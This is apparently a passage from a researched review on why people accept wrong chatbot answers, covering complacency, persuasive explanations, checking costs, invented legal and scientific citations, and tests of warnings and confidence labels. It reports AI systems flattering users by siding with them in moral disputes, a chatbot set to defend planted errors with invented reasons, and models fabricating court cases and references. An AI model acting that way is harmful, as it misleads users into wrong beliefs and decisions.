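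The second of these can produce apparent optimism even when people estimate their own risk and the average risk separately. In an invented example, a disease strikes 5% of people but everyone thinks it strikes 10%. Each person also knows whether they have a warning sign, which 80% of future patients have and 20% of everyone else. Reasoning correctly from the mistaken 10%, someone with the sign puts their own risk at 31%, and someone without it puts theirs at 2.7%. About 23% of people have the sign, so the average estimate of one's own risk is 9.2%. The group looks optimistic because 9.2% is below 10%, although its members greatly overestimate their risk, which is actually 5% on average.

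Good events can test the objection. Real optimists should expect more than their share of rare good events, but if the pattern is only statistical, a group should look pessimistic about them, because most people rightly expect to miss out. Some earlier studies had found that pessimism, along with optimism about common good events, as Harris and Hahn would predict. Harris and colleagues then ran five studies that controlled for the statistical problems and found no remaining optimism.

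The objection shows that a group's average can't prove a bias, but people may still be biased. Some researchers have instead asked people to estimate their chance of a misfortune, told them how common it is and asked them to estimate again. People changed their estimates more after good news than after bad. Critics argued that this method also has statistical flaws, defenders reported that the effect survived further tests, and the dispute continues. A better reply to the objection is to compare people's beliefs with known facts. Epidemiologists know roughly how much smoking raises the risk of lung cancer, so the finding that smokers underestimate the difference in risk between themselves and non-smokers doesn't depend on a group's answers averaging zero.

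For AI, the objection applies most strongly to the surveys in the United States, Taiwan and Poland, and the survey of ChatGPT users, because they measured perceived risk, influence or skill without knowing the actual level for each person. If about one user in ten comes to harm, as in the survey that *Ask ChatGPT* cites, most users would be right to think their risk is below average. The ratings of influence on the public have a related weakness. If AI misinformation seriously misleads a fifth of people, a respondent can reasonably say that it has a large influence on the public, and the other four-fifths can truthfully say that it has little influence on them.

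But the objection also depends on people having real information about their own risk, which users who miss errors often lack. The most telling evidence is from Chung and colleagues. If people felt more capable than others because they really knew more, the size of that gap should have followed their actual knowledge of ChatGPT, but it followed only what they thought they knew.

The objection has much less force against Xue and colleagues, because they compared self-rankings with scores. Ranks are spread evenly from 0 to 100, so people who knew their exact place would average 50, and random errors on a bounded scale would pull the average toward the middle, not up to 63. The objection also doesn't affect the finding that AI users overestimate their scores. The video study's comparison of good and bad performers is weaker. The bottom quarter got 45% right and placed themselves at the 59th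 percentile, while the top quarter got 82% right and placed themselves only at the 67th. But scores on 18 videos depend heavily on luck. If everyone had been equally skilled, chance alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 11 percentage points, and the actual figure was 14. Some of the worst performers were probably unlucky people whose self-ratings were reasonable.

Even an accurate comparison with other users may not protect anyone. If the average user accepts ten wrong answers a year and a careful user accepts six, the careful user is right to feel safer than average but has still accepted six wrong answers. Protection depends on whether people check when an answer is wrong, which they cannot learn by comparing themselves with others.

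### Does self-exemption lead to mistakes?

None of these studies of AI asked people to compare their own risk with other users' and then checked whether those who felt safer accepted more wrong answers. The older research gives reason to expect that they would. Weinstein found that optimism reduced students' interest in taking precautions because it made them worry less. *The (Un)desirable shield* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in a survey of 2,373 Americans about warning labels on political disinformation made with AI. People who thought the labels affected them personally were more likely to take steps such as improving their AI literacy, while those who thought the labels affected other people tended to support restrictive policies.

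However, feeling less gullible than the public may go with being more careful, at least in what people say they would do. In the first experiment by Chen and Chiu, people who thought others were more vulnerable than themselves were less willing to forward the false health messages and more willing to share them with a warning attached. Overrating oneself can also lead to underreliance. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) describes a study of 249 people in which those who overestimated their own competence tended to reject AI advice that they should have accepted. People who feel smarter than a chatbot may catch more of its errors but also reject more of its correct answers.

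Xue and colleagues' study of AI videos comes closest to connecting these beliefs with what people do. After each video, participants said how certain they were about whether AI had made it and how likely they would be to share it with family or friends. People who ranked themselves too high against others were not significantly more willing to share after accounting for other kinds of overconfidence. People who were too certain about particular videos were more willing to share them if they believed a human had made them, and less willing if they believed AI had. The study was correlational, and sharing a harmless cat video is a minor mistake. But it suggests that overrating yourself relative to others may matter less than being too sure about a particular video.

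## Why does a person who knows that AI errs miss a particular error?

Someone can know that chatbots make mistakes, including in the answers they get themselves, and still act on a wrong answer. To catch the error, they have to be paying attention when it appears, see some reason to doubt it, and have a way to check it. Even calm people with enough time often fail at this, and experiments in which researchers plant errors help explain why.

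### Attention falls when a system is usually right

Psychologists studied this problem in pilots and other operators of machines long before chatbots existed. Automation complacency means watching an automated system less closely than one should and missing its failures as a result. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, a paper that introduces a scale for measuring people's tendency toward complacency, reports that the problem affects experts as well as novices and is more likely when the system is highly reliable. In one experiment it describes, people caught more failures when the system failed more often, though they still did worse than people working by hand.

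Complacency is partly reasonable, because every good answer is evidence that the next will be good too. But people also can't stay attentive just by deciding to. According to *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, a review of research on operators, people get worse at noticing rare, unpredictable signals the longer they watch for them.

Rare errors are hard to spot, even for people whose only task is to find them. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) describes a study in which individuals sorting images missed more than half of the targets when only 10% of the images contained one. Combining several people's answers made this worse. If each of seven people independently misses 55% of the targets, a majority vote will miss about 61%. Showing a chatbot's answer to a few friends therefore adds little protection if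 each of them would probably miss the error too.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) reports an experiment on people who supervised an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks for its user. Some of the agent's work contained a hidden defect. Participants fixed 12 of 24 defects when the agent had visibly failed on the task just before, but 1 of 11 when it had done one task correctly in between. The numbers are small, and the paper treats the result as suggestive. But if a single success is enough to relax people, chatbot users will usually be relaxed, because a chatbot that is right 97 times in 100 gives an average of about 32 right answers between errors. Participants who missed a defect also often said they were highly confident in the work.

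By contrast, *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, a paper on automated aids, reports that people often underestimate how reliable an imperfect aid is, perhaps because they expect perfection and react strongly when they don't get it. Both findings can be true if the reaction depends on noticing the error. A user who sees a chatbot make a bad error may distrust the chatbot too much for a while, but a user who misses the error counts the answer as another correct one.

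### Explanations make wrong answers more convincing

Even an attentive user needs some sign that an answer is wrong, and the text itself rarely provides one. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024), in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, asked 301 people in the United States to estimate the probability that answers from GPT-3.5, PaLM2 and GPT-4o were right. These models are all much weaker than today's best. Each participant saw 40 questions with a model's answer and usually an explanation. When participants read the models' ordinary explanations, they overestimated the models' accuracy.

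Some of this overestimate may come from the choice of questions. The researchers deliberately included many that the models were unsure about, so the models got only 50% to 63% right, and a participant who judged them by their usual performance would have guessed too high. The choice of questions doesn't explain why participants were so bad at telling right answers from wrong ones. For a random pair of one right and one wrong answer, participants had rated the right one as more likely to be correct about 59 or 60 times in 100, when guessing would give 50. The models' internal probabilities ranked the right answer higher 75 to 78 times in 100. Those probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were doubtful, but the models' explanations didn't convey it.

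In a second experiment, Steyvers and colleagues varied the length of the explanations. People were most confident in long explanations, less confident in short ones, and least confident in a single sentence of about nine words. The extra text did not help them tell right answers from wrong ones.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 US adults eight difficult factual questions, each with two possible answers, and help from an invented assistant called Theta, which was wrong half the time. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer came with an explanation, links to sources, both or neither.

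| What came with Theta's answer | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

These rates of agreement with wrong answers are not typical of everyday use, because the researchers chose questions that fewer than half of pilot participants had answered correctly. The differences between the rows are more informative. Adding an explanation raised agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong answers by about 5. It also discouraged follow-up questions, which 65% of people were likely to ask after a wrong answer without an explanation, but only 28% after a wrong answer with one.

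Sources helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. When answers had no explanation, sources raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10. People were also less likely to accept a wrong answer when its explanation contradicted itself. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did so. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which makes Brazil's share about half. Participants still agreed with 69.7% of the wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, compared with 83.3% of those whose explanations didn't.

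*Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) reports a similar gap between confidence and accuracy. In the study, 28 people tried to predict how GPT-4 would answer a follow-up question. Reading the model's explanations raised their confidence from 3.21 to 4.38 out of 5, but their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%.

An AI answer can persuade people by sounding careful as well as by sounding certain, so careful wording is a poor sign of accuracy. In *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025), 304 people rated how strongly they believed a claim, read an AI response and then rated their belief again. Detailed responses in a moderately confident tone changed beliefs the most. Very confident responses also shifted beliefs but were less likely to make people switch sides.

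### People ask about what they don't know

The tenant with the eviction notice asks a chatbot about the deadline because they don't know it, so they also can't tell that 30 days is wrong. Steyvers and colleagues could measure this problem because participants also answered the multiple-choice questions themselves after seeing the model's answer. They chose the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different one, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Participants who considered themselves knowledgeable about a subject were no better at judging the model's answers on it. When the wording of an answer matched how sure the model was, people became better at recognising doubtful answers, but their own answers were no more accurate.

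*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) examined 122 questions on which an AI model had low confidence. One form of AI help raised people's accuracy well above their unaided level on the 46 questions the model got right, but did not meaningfully raise it on the 76 the model got wrong.

Lack of knowledge can't be the whole explanation, though, because people also follow bad advice on puzzles they could solve by thinking. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) summarises three experiments by Shaw and Nave, in which 1,372 people took an adapted Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of short puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Participants could consult an AI assistant, and the researchers varied whether its advice was right. Bad advice made people less accurate than those who had no assistant. Consulting it also made people more confident, even when it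 led them to the wrong answer. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning that people adopt an AI answer with little scrutiny and let it override their own judgment.

What people do before and after reading an answer may therefore matter as much as what they know. In *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) recorded the clicks, scrolling and typing of 77 people who used a chatbot to rank survival equipment, summarise an article and plan a trip to Copenhagen. The researchers had planted plausible errors in the chatbot's answers. In the trip-planning task, people who kept more of the errors tended to copy and paste five or six times a minute, often whole paragraphs. Those who kept fewer tended to do so one to three times a minute and sometimes edited the text afterwards. People who kept fewer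 errors also tended to read the task carefully before using the chatbot, and some said they already had a rough idea of the answer.

On the ranking task, some of the people who relied most on the chatbot hesitated and questioned it, but still accepted its answer. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to stand by its errors and invent plausible reasons for them. This made the test harder than usual, but it still shows the weakness of asking a chatbot to check itself. Liu and colleagues did not test whether changing these habits would reduce errors, and careful people may both read more and catch more errors.

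In the study by Kim and colleagues, 189 of the 308 participants never clicked on a source. On questions that Theta got wrong, people who clicked were right more often than those who had sources but did not click (37% compared with 24%). Most of them still gave the wrong answer, even though the sources were real, relevant and mostly accurate.

### Flattery that seems objective

Someone who asks a chatbot whether they treated a friend badly cannot look up the answer to check whether the reply is sycophantic. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, Science, 2026) measured how common such replies are. Across 11 models, AI endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The study also used 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, all of which the community had judged to be in the wrong.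 On average, the models sided with the poster in 51% of them.

The replies often sounded neutral. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) describes a user who had spent two years pretending to a girlfriend that they were unemployed. The model called this "unconventional" but said it seemed to come from "a genuine desire to understand the true dynamics of your relationship".

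Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a chatbot over eight rounds. The chatbot approved of what some participants had done and disapproved of what others had done. Participants with the approving chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right on a seven-point scale and were about half a point less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more willing to use it again. According to Stanford, participants called the approving and disapproving chatbots objective at the same rate.

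In the experiment that bears most directly on awareness, 801 people read a reply about an imagined conflict. The researchers told some of them that a person had written it and others that an AI had, although AI had written all the replies. People who believed that the reply came from an AI trusted it less and rated it as lower in quality, but a flattering reply influenced them just as much as it influenced those who believed a person had written it. They may have doubted AI in general without thinking of flattery in particular. However, Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, told Stanford that users know that models flatter them, but not that this makes them "more self-centered, more morally dogmatic".

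The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) report telling the disapproving chatbot to treat users' actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". Some of the gap may therefore come from harsh replies that made people feel worse about themselves, and the experiments had no neutral chatbot to separate this from the effect of flattery. In the live chats, nobody knew who had been in the right, so some people may have been justified in feeling vindicated. The researchers measured what people intended, not whether they later apologised, but they did find a difference in letters that participants wrote to the other person. About 75% of those who had received disapproving replies apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received flattering ones.

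### When is it worth checking?

Some errors get through because users sensibly decide not to check. A check takes time, and it is worthwhile, on average, only if the chance of an error multiplied by the loss it would cause, measured in time, is greater than the time the check takes. Suppose 97% of answers are right and a check takes 3 minutes. Checking 100 answers takes 300 minutes and catches 3 errors, so it is worthwhile only if each error would cause a loss equivalent to more than 100 minutes. If 99.5% of answers are right, the threshold rises to 600 minutes (3 ÷ 0.005).

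| Share of answers that are right | Checking pays if an error costs more than (3-minute check) | Checking pays if an error costs more than (30-minute check) |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30 minutes | 300 minutes |
| 97% | 100 minutes | 1,000 minutes |
| 99.5% | 600 minutes | 6,000 minutes |

The last column could describe someone who doesn't know where to look or can't easily understand what they find. Checking takes the most effort for people who know the least about a subject, so they have the most reason to skip it, even though they are also the least able to spot an error without checking.

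Better systems therefore make it more reasonable to skip checks, so the errors that remain get less scrutiny. Suppose that users ask 1,000 questions, that checking an answer takes 3 minutes, and that acting on a wrong answer loses them 300 minutes, for example through a wasted journey to a government office. At 97% accuracy, checking saves time on average, so the users spend 3,000 minutes checking and catch all 30 errors. At 99.5%, checking would take more time than it saves, so they check nothing and lose 1,500 minutes to 5 errors. The total time lost has halved, but the number of errors that do harm has risen from none to 5, and the loss falls entirely on the people who got those 5 answers.

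The calculation assumes that a check always works. If checking finds only half of the errors, every threshold doubles. Users must also know roughly how accurate the chatbot is on their kind of question and how bad a mistake would be.

One compromise is to check only the answers that feel doubtful, as some of the people Kelley and colleagues surveyed said they do. This works badly if doubt is a weak guide. Suppose that 30 of 1,000 answers are wrong and a user checks the 100 that feel most doubtful. If the user has the ability to spot errors that Steyvers and colleagues measured, and feelings of doubt follow a bell curve, they would catch about 5 of the 30. Checking 100 answers at random would catch about 3. If the user could see the models' internal probabilities and check the 100 least certain answers, they would catch about 11.

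The tenant with the eviction notice should still have checked. If losing the home would mean 200 hours of trouble, a 3-minute check is worth the time unless the chance of an error is below 1 in 4,000. This supports the claim that users should check when the stakes are high. But people don't do this calculation each time. They get into the habit of not checking over hundreds of questions about recipes and spelling, where skipping the check was right, and they can carry that habit over when they type a question about an eviction notice into the same chat window.

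### Lawyers and scientists

Professionals ought to do better than the people in these experiments, because they know their subject, have a duty to check and can face consequences if they don't. Some expect their expertise to protect them. *Why expertise won't protect you from AI's influence* (Requarth, 2026) describes a senior neuroscientist who uses AI feedback on grant proposals and doesn't worry about its influence because her "mind is active".

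The best-known test involves lawyers. In 2023 a New York lawyer, Steven Schwartz, submitted court cases that ChatGPT had invented. He told the judge he had not known that ChatGPT could make cases up, and he had even asked it whether one of them was real. Software developer Simon Willison wrote at the time that the story would probably "inoculate" many lawyers against the same mistake. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, Willison (2025) called that assumption naive.

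Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a public database of court decisions that found or implied that someone had relied on material invented by AI, usually citations of cases that don't exist. The database had about 712 decisions in late December 2025, around 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By 10 October 2026 it had 2,184, including 1,492 from the United States, according to the software vendor Vaquill (2026). That is an increase of about five a day.

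Among the 50 newest entries that Charlotin listed in early May 2026, 28 involved people who represented themselves and 18 involved lawyers. The rest included an arbitrator, a prosecutor and two judges, so invented cases sometimes got past people whose job is to judge arguments. Half of the 18 lawyers had to pay between $1,000 and $17,200.

By 2026, lawyers could no longer easily plead ignorance as Schwartz had. One of the 18 blamed viruses and malware, and the court imposed a $1,500 penalty. Three others had used specialist legal products, which a lawyer might reasonably trust more than a general chatbot. But UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 article that found leading AI tools for legal research hallucinated at rates of 17% to 33%. At those rates, a 3-minute check is worthwhile whenever an error would waste more than about 9 to 18 minutes, and even the smallest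 of these fines is a far greater loss than that. A sensible decision to save time therefore can't explain most of these lapses. Inattention, misplaced trust, pressure of work and failure to do the job properly are likelier causes.

Scientists' reference lists provide a second test. In May 2026, Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues published a letter in The Lancet on invented references in biomedical papers. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that about 1 in 2,828 papers from 2023 cited at least one paper that did not exist, compared with 1 in 458 for 2025 and 1 in 277 for the first seven weeks of 2026.

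HealthDay reported that the team had used AI to examine almost 2.5 million papers and found 4,046 invented references in 2,810 of them. They left out the 23% of references that lacked an identification number from PubMed, the main index of biomedical research. The true total is probably higher, because invented references seem especially likely to lack a genuine PubMed number. But AI may not be responsible for all of them. beSpacific's *Fabricated citations* reproduces the opening of the letter, which also lists deliberate misconduct and paper mills, businesses that sell fake research papers, as possible causes.

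These rising figures alone can't show whether professionals are becoming more careless or whether publicity about hallucinations has had any effect, because use of AI has risen too. Suppose that every invented reference came from a chatbot and that 2% of papers in 2023 had authors who used one to find references. The 1 in 2,828 papers with an invented reference would then be about 1.8% of the papers written with a chatbot's help. If 40% of papers in early 2026 had such authors, the 1 in 277 would be about 0.9% of them. The share of all papers with an invented reference would have risen tenfold, even though authors who used chatbots had become about half as likely to let one through. The 2% and 40% are made up, but without real figures we can't tell from the audit whether authors are becoming more careful or less.

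Charlotin's database is even harder to interpret because it counts decisions without showing how many court filings involved AI. Awareness itself can raise the count, as judges and opposing lawyers learn to look for invented cases. The database also misses invented cases that nobody noticed.

The figures show that wide publicity and professional duty have not been enough to prevent these errors, even though looking up a case or a paper usually takes only minutes. The errors also matter to people who never used a chatbot, because someone who reads 277 biomedical papers from early 2026 can expect about one to cite research that does not exist, whether or not researchers have become more careful since 2023.

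## Do warnings shown at the moment of use help?

A warning shown when people are about to rely on an AI answer could remind them that AI makes mistakes. Some warnings are disclaimers, like the line under ChatGPT's chat window. Others are specific warnings, which are tied to a particular answer, topic or known bias. Studies of both kinds have had mixed results, partly because researchers measure the effects differently.

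### How to score a warning

In an invented example, an AI answers 100 two-option questions and gets 70 right and 30 wrong. Users who see no warning follow 65 of the right answers and 24 of the wrong ones. Rejecting a wrong answer means choosing the right one, so the 6 wrong answers they reject bring their score to 65 + 6 = 71. Users who see a warning follow 52 of the right answers and 15 of the wrong ones. They reject the other 15 wrong answers, so they score 52 + 15 = 67.

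| | No warning | Warning |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers followed, out of 70 | 65 | 52 |
| Wrong answers followed, out of 30 | 24 | 15 |
| Overreliance (share of wrong answers followed) | 80% | 50% |
| Underreliance (share of right answers rejected) | 7% | 26% |
| Score out of 100 | 71 | 67 |

The warning prevented 9 mistakes but caused 13 new ones. A researcher who measured only overreliance would miss the new mistakes and report a large success. The warned users would have done better by following the AI every time, which scores 70.

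The same warning would help if the AI were less accurate. If users kept following right and wrong answers at the rates in the table, the warning would raise their score only when the AI was right less than about 62% of the time. With an AI that is right half the time, warned users would score about 62 and unwarned users about 56. With an AI that is right 97% of the time, warned users would score about 74 and unwarned users about 91. Many experiments use an AI that is wrong half the time so that participants meet enough errors to study. This design favours any warning that simply makes people more suspicious.

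The score also counts all mistakes equally. If following a wrong answer is more than about 1.4 times as harmful as rejecting a right one (13 ÷ 9), the warned users are better off despite their lower score. Someone asking whether two medicines are safe together might accept rejecting more right answers in order to follow fewer wrong ones.

### Warnings that made little difference

Warnings have worked poorly against AI that nudges people's opinions. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments by Sterling Williams-Ceci of Cornell University and colleagues, published in Science Advances, in which 2,582 people wrote short essays about public issues. Some wrote with an AI assistant that the researchers had set up to favour one side. It suggested phrases of about 24 words, which participants could accept with a keypress.

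In the first experiment, 1,485 people wrote about standardised testing in schools. On a five-point scale, those who used the assistant ended up nearly half a point closer to its position than those who wrote unaided. Even the 30% or so who accepted none of its suggestions moved towards its position. Reading the same arguments as a list before writing had a weaker effect.

The preprint *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues* reports that warning people about an assistant's bias, either before or straight after they used it, did not reduce its influence on their attitudes. In its second experiment, researchers measured the opinions of 1,097 people and, weeks later, had them write with the assistant about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. They told some participants before the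 task that the assistant was biased and told others straight afterwards.

The warning concerned a bias that the researchers had introduced themselves, so vagueness can't explain why it failed. Its timing may have mattered. Williams-Ceci told Dolan that people might need a warning alongside the biased suggestions. Many participants also seem not to have noticed that they needed one. Most of those who saw biased suggestions called the AI reasonable and balanced, and most denied that it had influenced their thinking. The experiments measured opinions soon after a single writing session, so the change may have faded later.

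Deepfakes, realistic AI-made videos of people doing or saying things they never did, pose a similar problem. Simon Clark and Stephan Lewandowsky, psychologists at the University of Bristol, showed participants a deepfake in which someone appeared to confess to a crime or other wrongdoing. Some participants first read that the whole video was fake, which is about as specific as a warning can be. Many of them still relied on the confession when judging the person's guilt, including people who said they believed the warning. Some may have thought the questions were about the story in the video, not about real events.

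Disclaimers also have a poor record of protecting people from factual errors. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed research relevant to the AI advisers organisations offer to customers, patients or staff. They concluded that general warnings had the weakest and most mixed effects. In one experiment they reviewed, medical students used ChatGPT to help with diagnoses, and the standard line "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how much they followed its advice. In another, researchers made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not significantly reduce the influence of specific AI-written false claims.

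Blanchard and colleagues also point out that most experiments measure only whether people followed the answer. When a warning fails, people may have ignored it, doubted the answer without checking it, or checked it and missed the error. A better warning could help in the first case, but the other two require easier checking or better sources.

A disclaimer might even increase trust by making a system seem honest. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) asked 52 people to rate short paragraphs of advice about money, health and AI. Some had no disclaimer, and others had one in small print, in bold or in a banner at the top. One respondent said the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations, which increased their confidence.

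A few comments can't show that disclaimers increase trust on average, and the survey's figures don't either. The disclaimer's position did not significantly affect how much people said it influenced them. That measure was also unreliable, since people who saw no disclaimer rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, almost as high as the 3.26 from people who saw the banner.

### Warnings that helped

Vicente and Matute (2026) obtained better results with a task in which people could see the AI's errors for themselves. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, they asked 616 people in three experiments to imagine that they were clinicians. Participants decided whether each patient had an invented disease by judging whether a picture of tissue contained more dark or light cells. A simulated AI recommended an answer for the first 60 pictures, and participants then judged another 25 without it.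 Ten of the recommendations were wrong, all on the same type of picture, in which one colour made up 60% of the cells.

In the first experiment, some participants read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong. The other two experiments used a general warning that AI systems can make mistakes and be biased. The table shows how often people misjudged the type of picture that the AI always got wrong.

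| Experiment | Warned, AI on | Not warned, AI on | Warned, AI off | Not warned, AI off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First (20% wrong) | 13% | 29% | 7% | 19% |
| Second (general warning) | 17% | 30% | 14% | 28% |
| Third (same general warning) | 32% | 35% | 15% | 24% |

The warnings roughly halved the errors in the first two experiments. In the third, which repeated the second with an extra group, they had little benefit while the AI was on. When the second and third experiments are combined, the error rate is about 24% with the general warning and 32% without it, so the warning probably helps, but by less than the second experiment suggested.

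Vicente and Matute conclude from the third experiment that the warning gave some protection after the AI was turned off, because only the unwarned group then did significantly worse than people who had never had the AI's help. This is weaker evidence than a direct comparison of the warned and unwarned groups, which showed no significant difference.

Another group in the first experiment read the same fact stated as accuracy, that 80% of the recommendations were correct. They made errors on 20% of the affected pictures, which falls between the 13% and 29% in the table. Vicente and Matute conclude that stating the risk of error is better than stating the accuracy, but the difference between the two wordings was not significant.

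The people who received no figure for how often the AI was wrong later estimated its error rate most accurately, at 22% when the true rate was 17%. The group who had read "20% wrong" estimated 27%. Yet the group given no figure made the most errors. In the third experiment, more than 80% of the people who had used the AI said they had noticed it making mistakes. They knew roughly how unreliable it was, but still often accepted its wrong recommendations.

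These experiments avoid one weakness of the scoring example, because warned participants did no worse on the pictures that the AI judged correctly. That is probably because the task was easy. People who worked without AI misjudged only 4% of the pictures on which the AI would have misled them. Warned participants could have caught nearly every error just by looking, but in the third experiment they still missed about a third. The tenant with the eviction notice can't check the deadline just by looking at the screen.

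### A tutor that asked students to check

*Disclosures & Disclaimers* (Bo, Kumar and colleagues) tested warnings on students whose answers counted towards a real course. In spring 2024, 199 students in a database course at a Canadian university attempted a hard question alone, then revised their answers with a tutor built on GPT-4. For some students, the researchers told the tutor to end its replies with a reminder to check what it had said.

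The tutor gave poor help on this question, so students lost an average of 0.10 marks out of 1 by revising their answers. Those who saw the reminders lost 0.05, compared with 0.14 for those who didn't. If the reminders did nothing, a gap that large would arise by chance about 6% of the time, just above the usual 5% cutoff. Students who saw the reminders also wrote longer messages to the tutor, averaging 26 words compared with 22, perhaps because they explained their questions more carefully.

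The students were already somewhat wary of AI before the task, rating their trust in chatbots' accuracy and reliability at an average of 3.15 out of 7. Yet their confidence in their answers rose by almost a point out of 7 while their marks fell. Because the tutor's help was so poor, the experiment can't show whether the reminders made students better at telling good help from bad or just less willing to change their answers. Some students did not think checking should be their job, and one wanted a guarantee that the tutor's mistakes would count against the tutor and not the student.

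### Wording that admits doubt

An AI can also express doubt about a particular answer. In *I'm Not Sure, But…*, Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked 404 people eight yes-or-no medical questions that most people could not answer from memory. Some also saw answers from a fictional search engine, which were right for four questions and wrong for the other four. Half of these answers began with a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but" for some participants, and "It's not clear, but" for others. Everyone could look things up online.

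| What people saw | Correct overall | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI answers with no expression of doubt | 63.9% | 88.5% | 33.0% |
| AI answers, half with "It's not clear, but" | 67.9% | 88.7% | 40.1% |
| AI answers, half with "I'm not sure, but" | 72.8% | 90.2% | 47.8% |
| No AI answers | 74.2% | 77.9% | 64.7% |

The phrase "I'm not sure, but" raised overall accuracy by almost nine points without making people reject more right answers. The smaller gain from "It's not clear, but" was not statistically significant. People may have interpreted the two phrases differently. About 21% of those who saw "I'm not sure" attributed the doubt to the AI's limits, compared with 7% of those who saw "It's not clear". The second group was more likely to attribute it to conflicting information or a hard question.

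Even with the better phrase, people did far worse on the questions that the AI got wrong than people who had no AI, probably because they used the AI instead of other sources. Of those without AI, 93% said they had based their answers on their own internet search, compared with 19% of those who saw AI answers without expressions of doubt. Within the "I'm not sure" group, people were more likely to search when an answer carried the phrase (34%) than when it didn't (23%), so the wording prompted some of them to check.

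Kim and colleagues attached the phrases expressing doubt at random, so an answer with one was no more likely to be wrong than an answer without one. "It's not clear" reduced participants' accuracy from 94.8% to 83.1% when the AI was right and raised it from 32.8% to 48.0% when the AI was wrong. At those rates, the phrase improves accuracy on average only if the answer has less than about a 57% chance of being right. For "I'm not sure", the threshold is roughly 70%. An AI that is usually right would therefore make its users less accurate by expressing doubt about every answer, but could make them more accurate by expressing doubt only when it had good reason.

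The phrases also had a commercial drawback, because people who saw "I'm not sure" were less inclined to use the system again. Some participants didn't take the phrases as a sign to check the AI's answers. One thought the AI expressed doubt "to appear more human, encourage confidence, and appear thoughtful", and another thought it was avoiding responsibility for mistakes.

### Labels that show confidence

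Warren, Eser and colleagues (2026), several of whom worked at Meta, ran a much larger experiment in *When Should I Trust This?* They showed 5,151 American users of generative AI a screenshot of a chatbot giving a right or wrong answer to a question about a house plant, a physics problem or the dose of a blood pressure drug. Most participants also saw an indicator of how reliable the answer was, such as a confidence label, a percentage or icons for its sources. The confidence indicators did not depend on whether the answer was right.

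Participants rated answers marked as high confidence at 3.77 out of 5 for accuracy, and those marked as low confidence at 3.62. They rated correct answers at 3.78 and wrong answers, one of which gave a starting dose five times too high, at 3.63. The arbitrary confidence label therefore affected ratings about as much as whether the answer was correct, and neither had much effect.

This is only weak evidence that warnings work. Warren and colleagues asked participants for their opinions of a screenshot and did not observe whether anyone acted on the answer. Differences between types of indicator were small, and they disappeared once participants learned whether the answer was right. People were more sceptical of the medical answers, but each medical answer also advised them to consult a healthcare professional, so the study can't separate the effect of that advice from the effect of the topic.

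Before the experiment, the researchers interviewed eight young AI users, who disagreed about what "confidence" meant. Some thought 85% was the chance that the answer was right. Others took it as the share of the answer that was accurate, or as a measure of how closely the answer matched its source. One took high confidence to mean the AI had already double-checked, so there was no need to check again. A label read that way could reduce checking. In the experiment, participants' trust fell sharply when they learned that an answer had been wrong, and high-confidence labels made the fall larger on average.

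### Three interventions side by side

Most studies test one kind of warning, so their results are hard to compare. *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three ways of presenting GPT-4o's advice in an experiment with 400 people. The first added a disclaimer after every piece of advice, reminding people to verify it. The second highlighted the words the model had been least confident in when generating the text. The third left out the final answer, so people had to work it out from the explanation.

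Each participant answered two logic questions from the Law School Admission Test (LSAT) and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered alone first, then saw the advice and answered again. The advice was good about as often as it was bad. The researchers looked only at cases where the advice differed from the person's first answer. They divided the share of helpful advice that people followed by the share of unhelpful advice they followed. A ratio of 1 means people can't tell helpful advice from unhelpful advice, and a higher ratio means they do so better. These are the results for the logic questions.

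| How the advice appeared | Helpful advice followed | Unhelpful advice rejected | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advice alone | 66% | 44% | 1.17 |
| With a disclaimer | 71% | 56% | 1.62 |
| With uncertain words highlighted | 52% | 62% | 1.35 |
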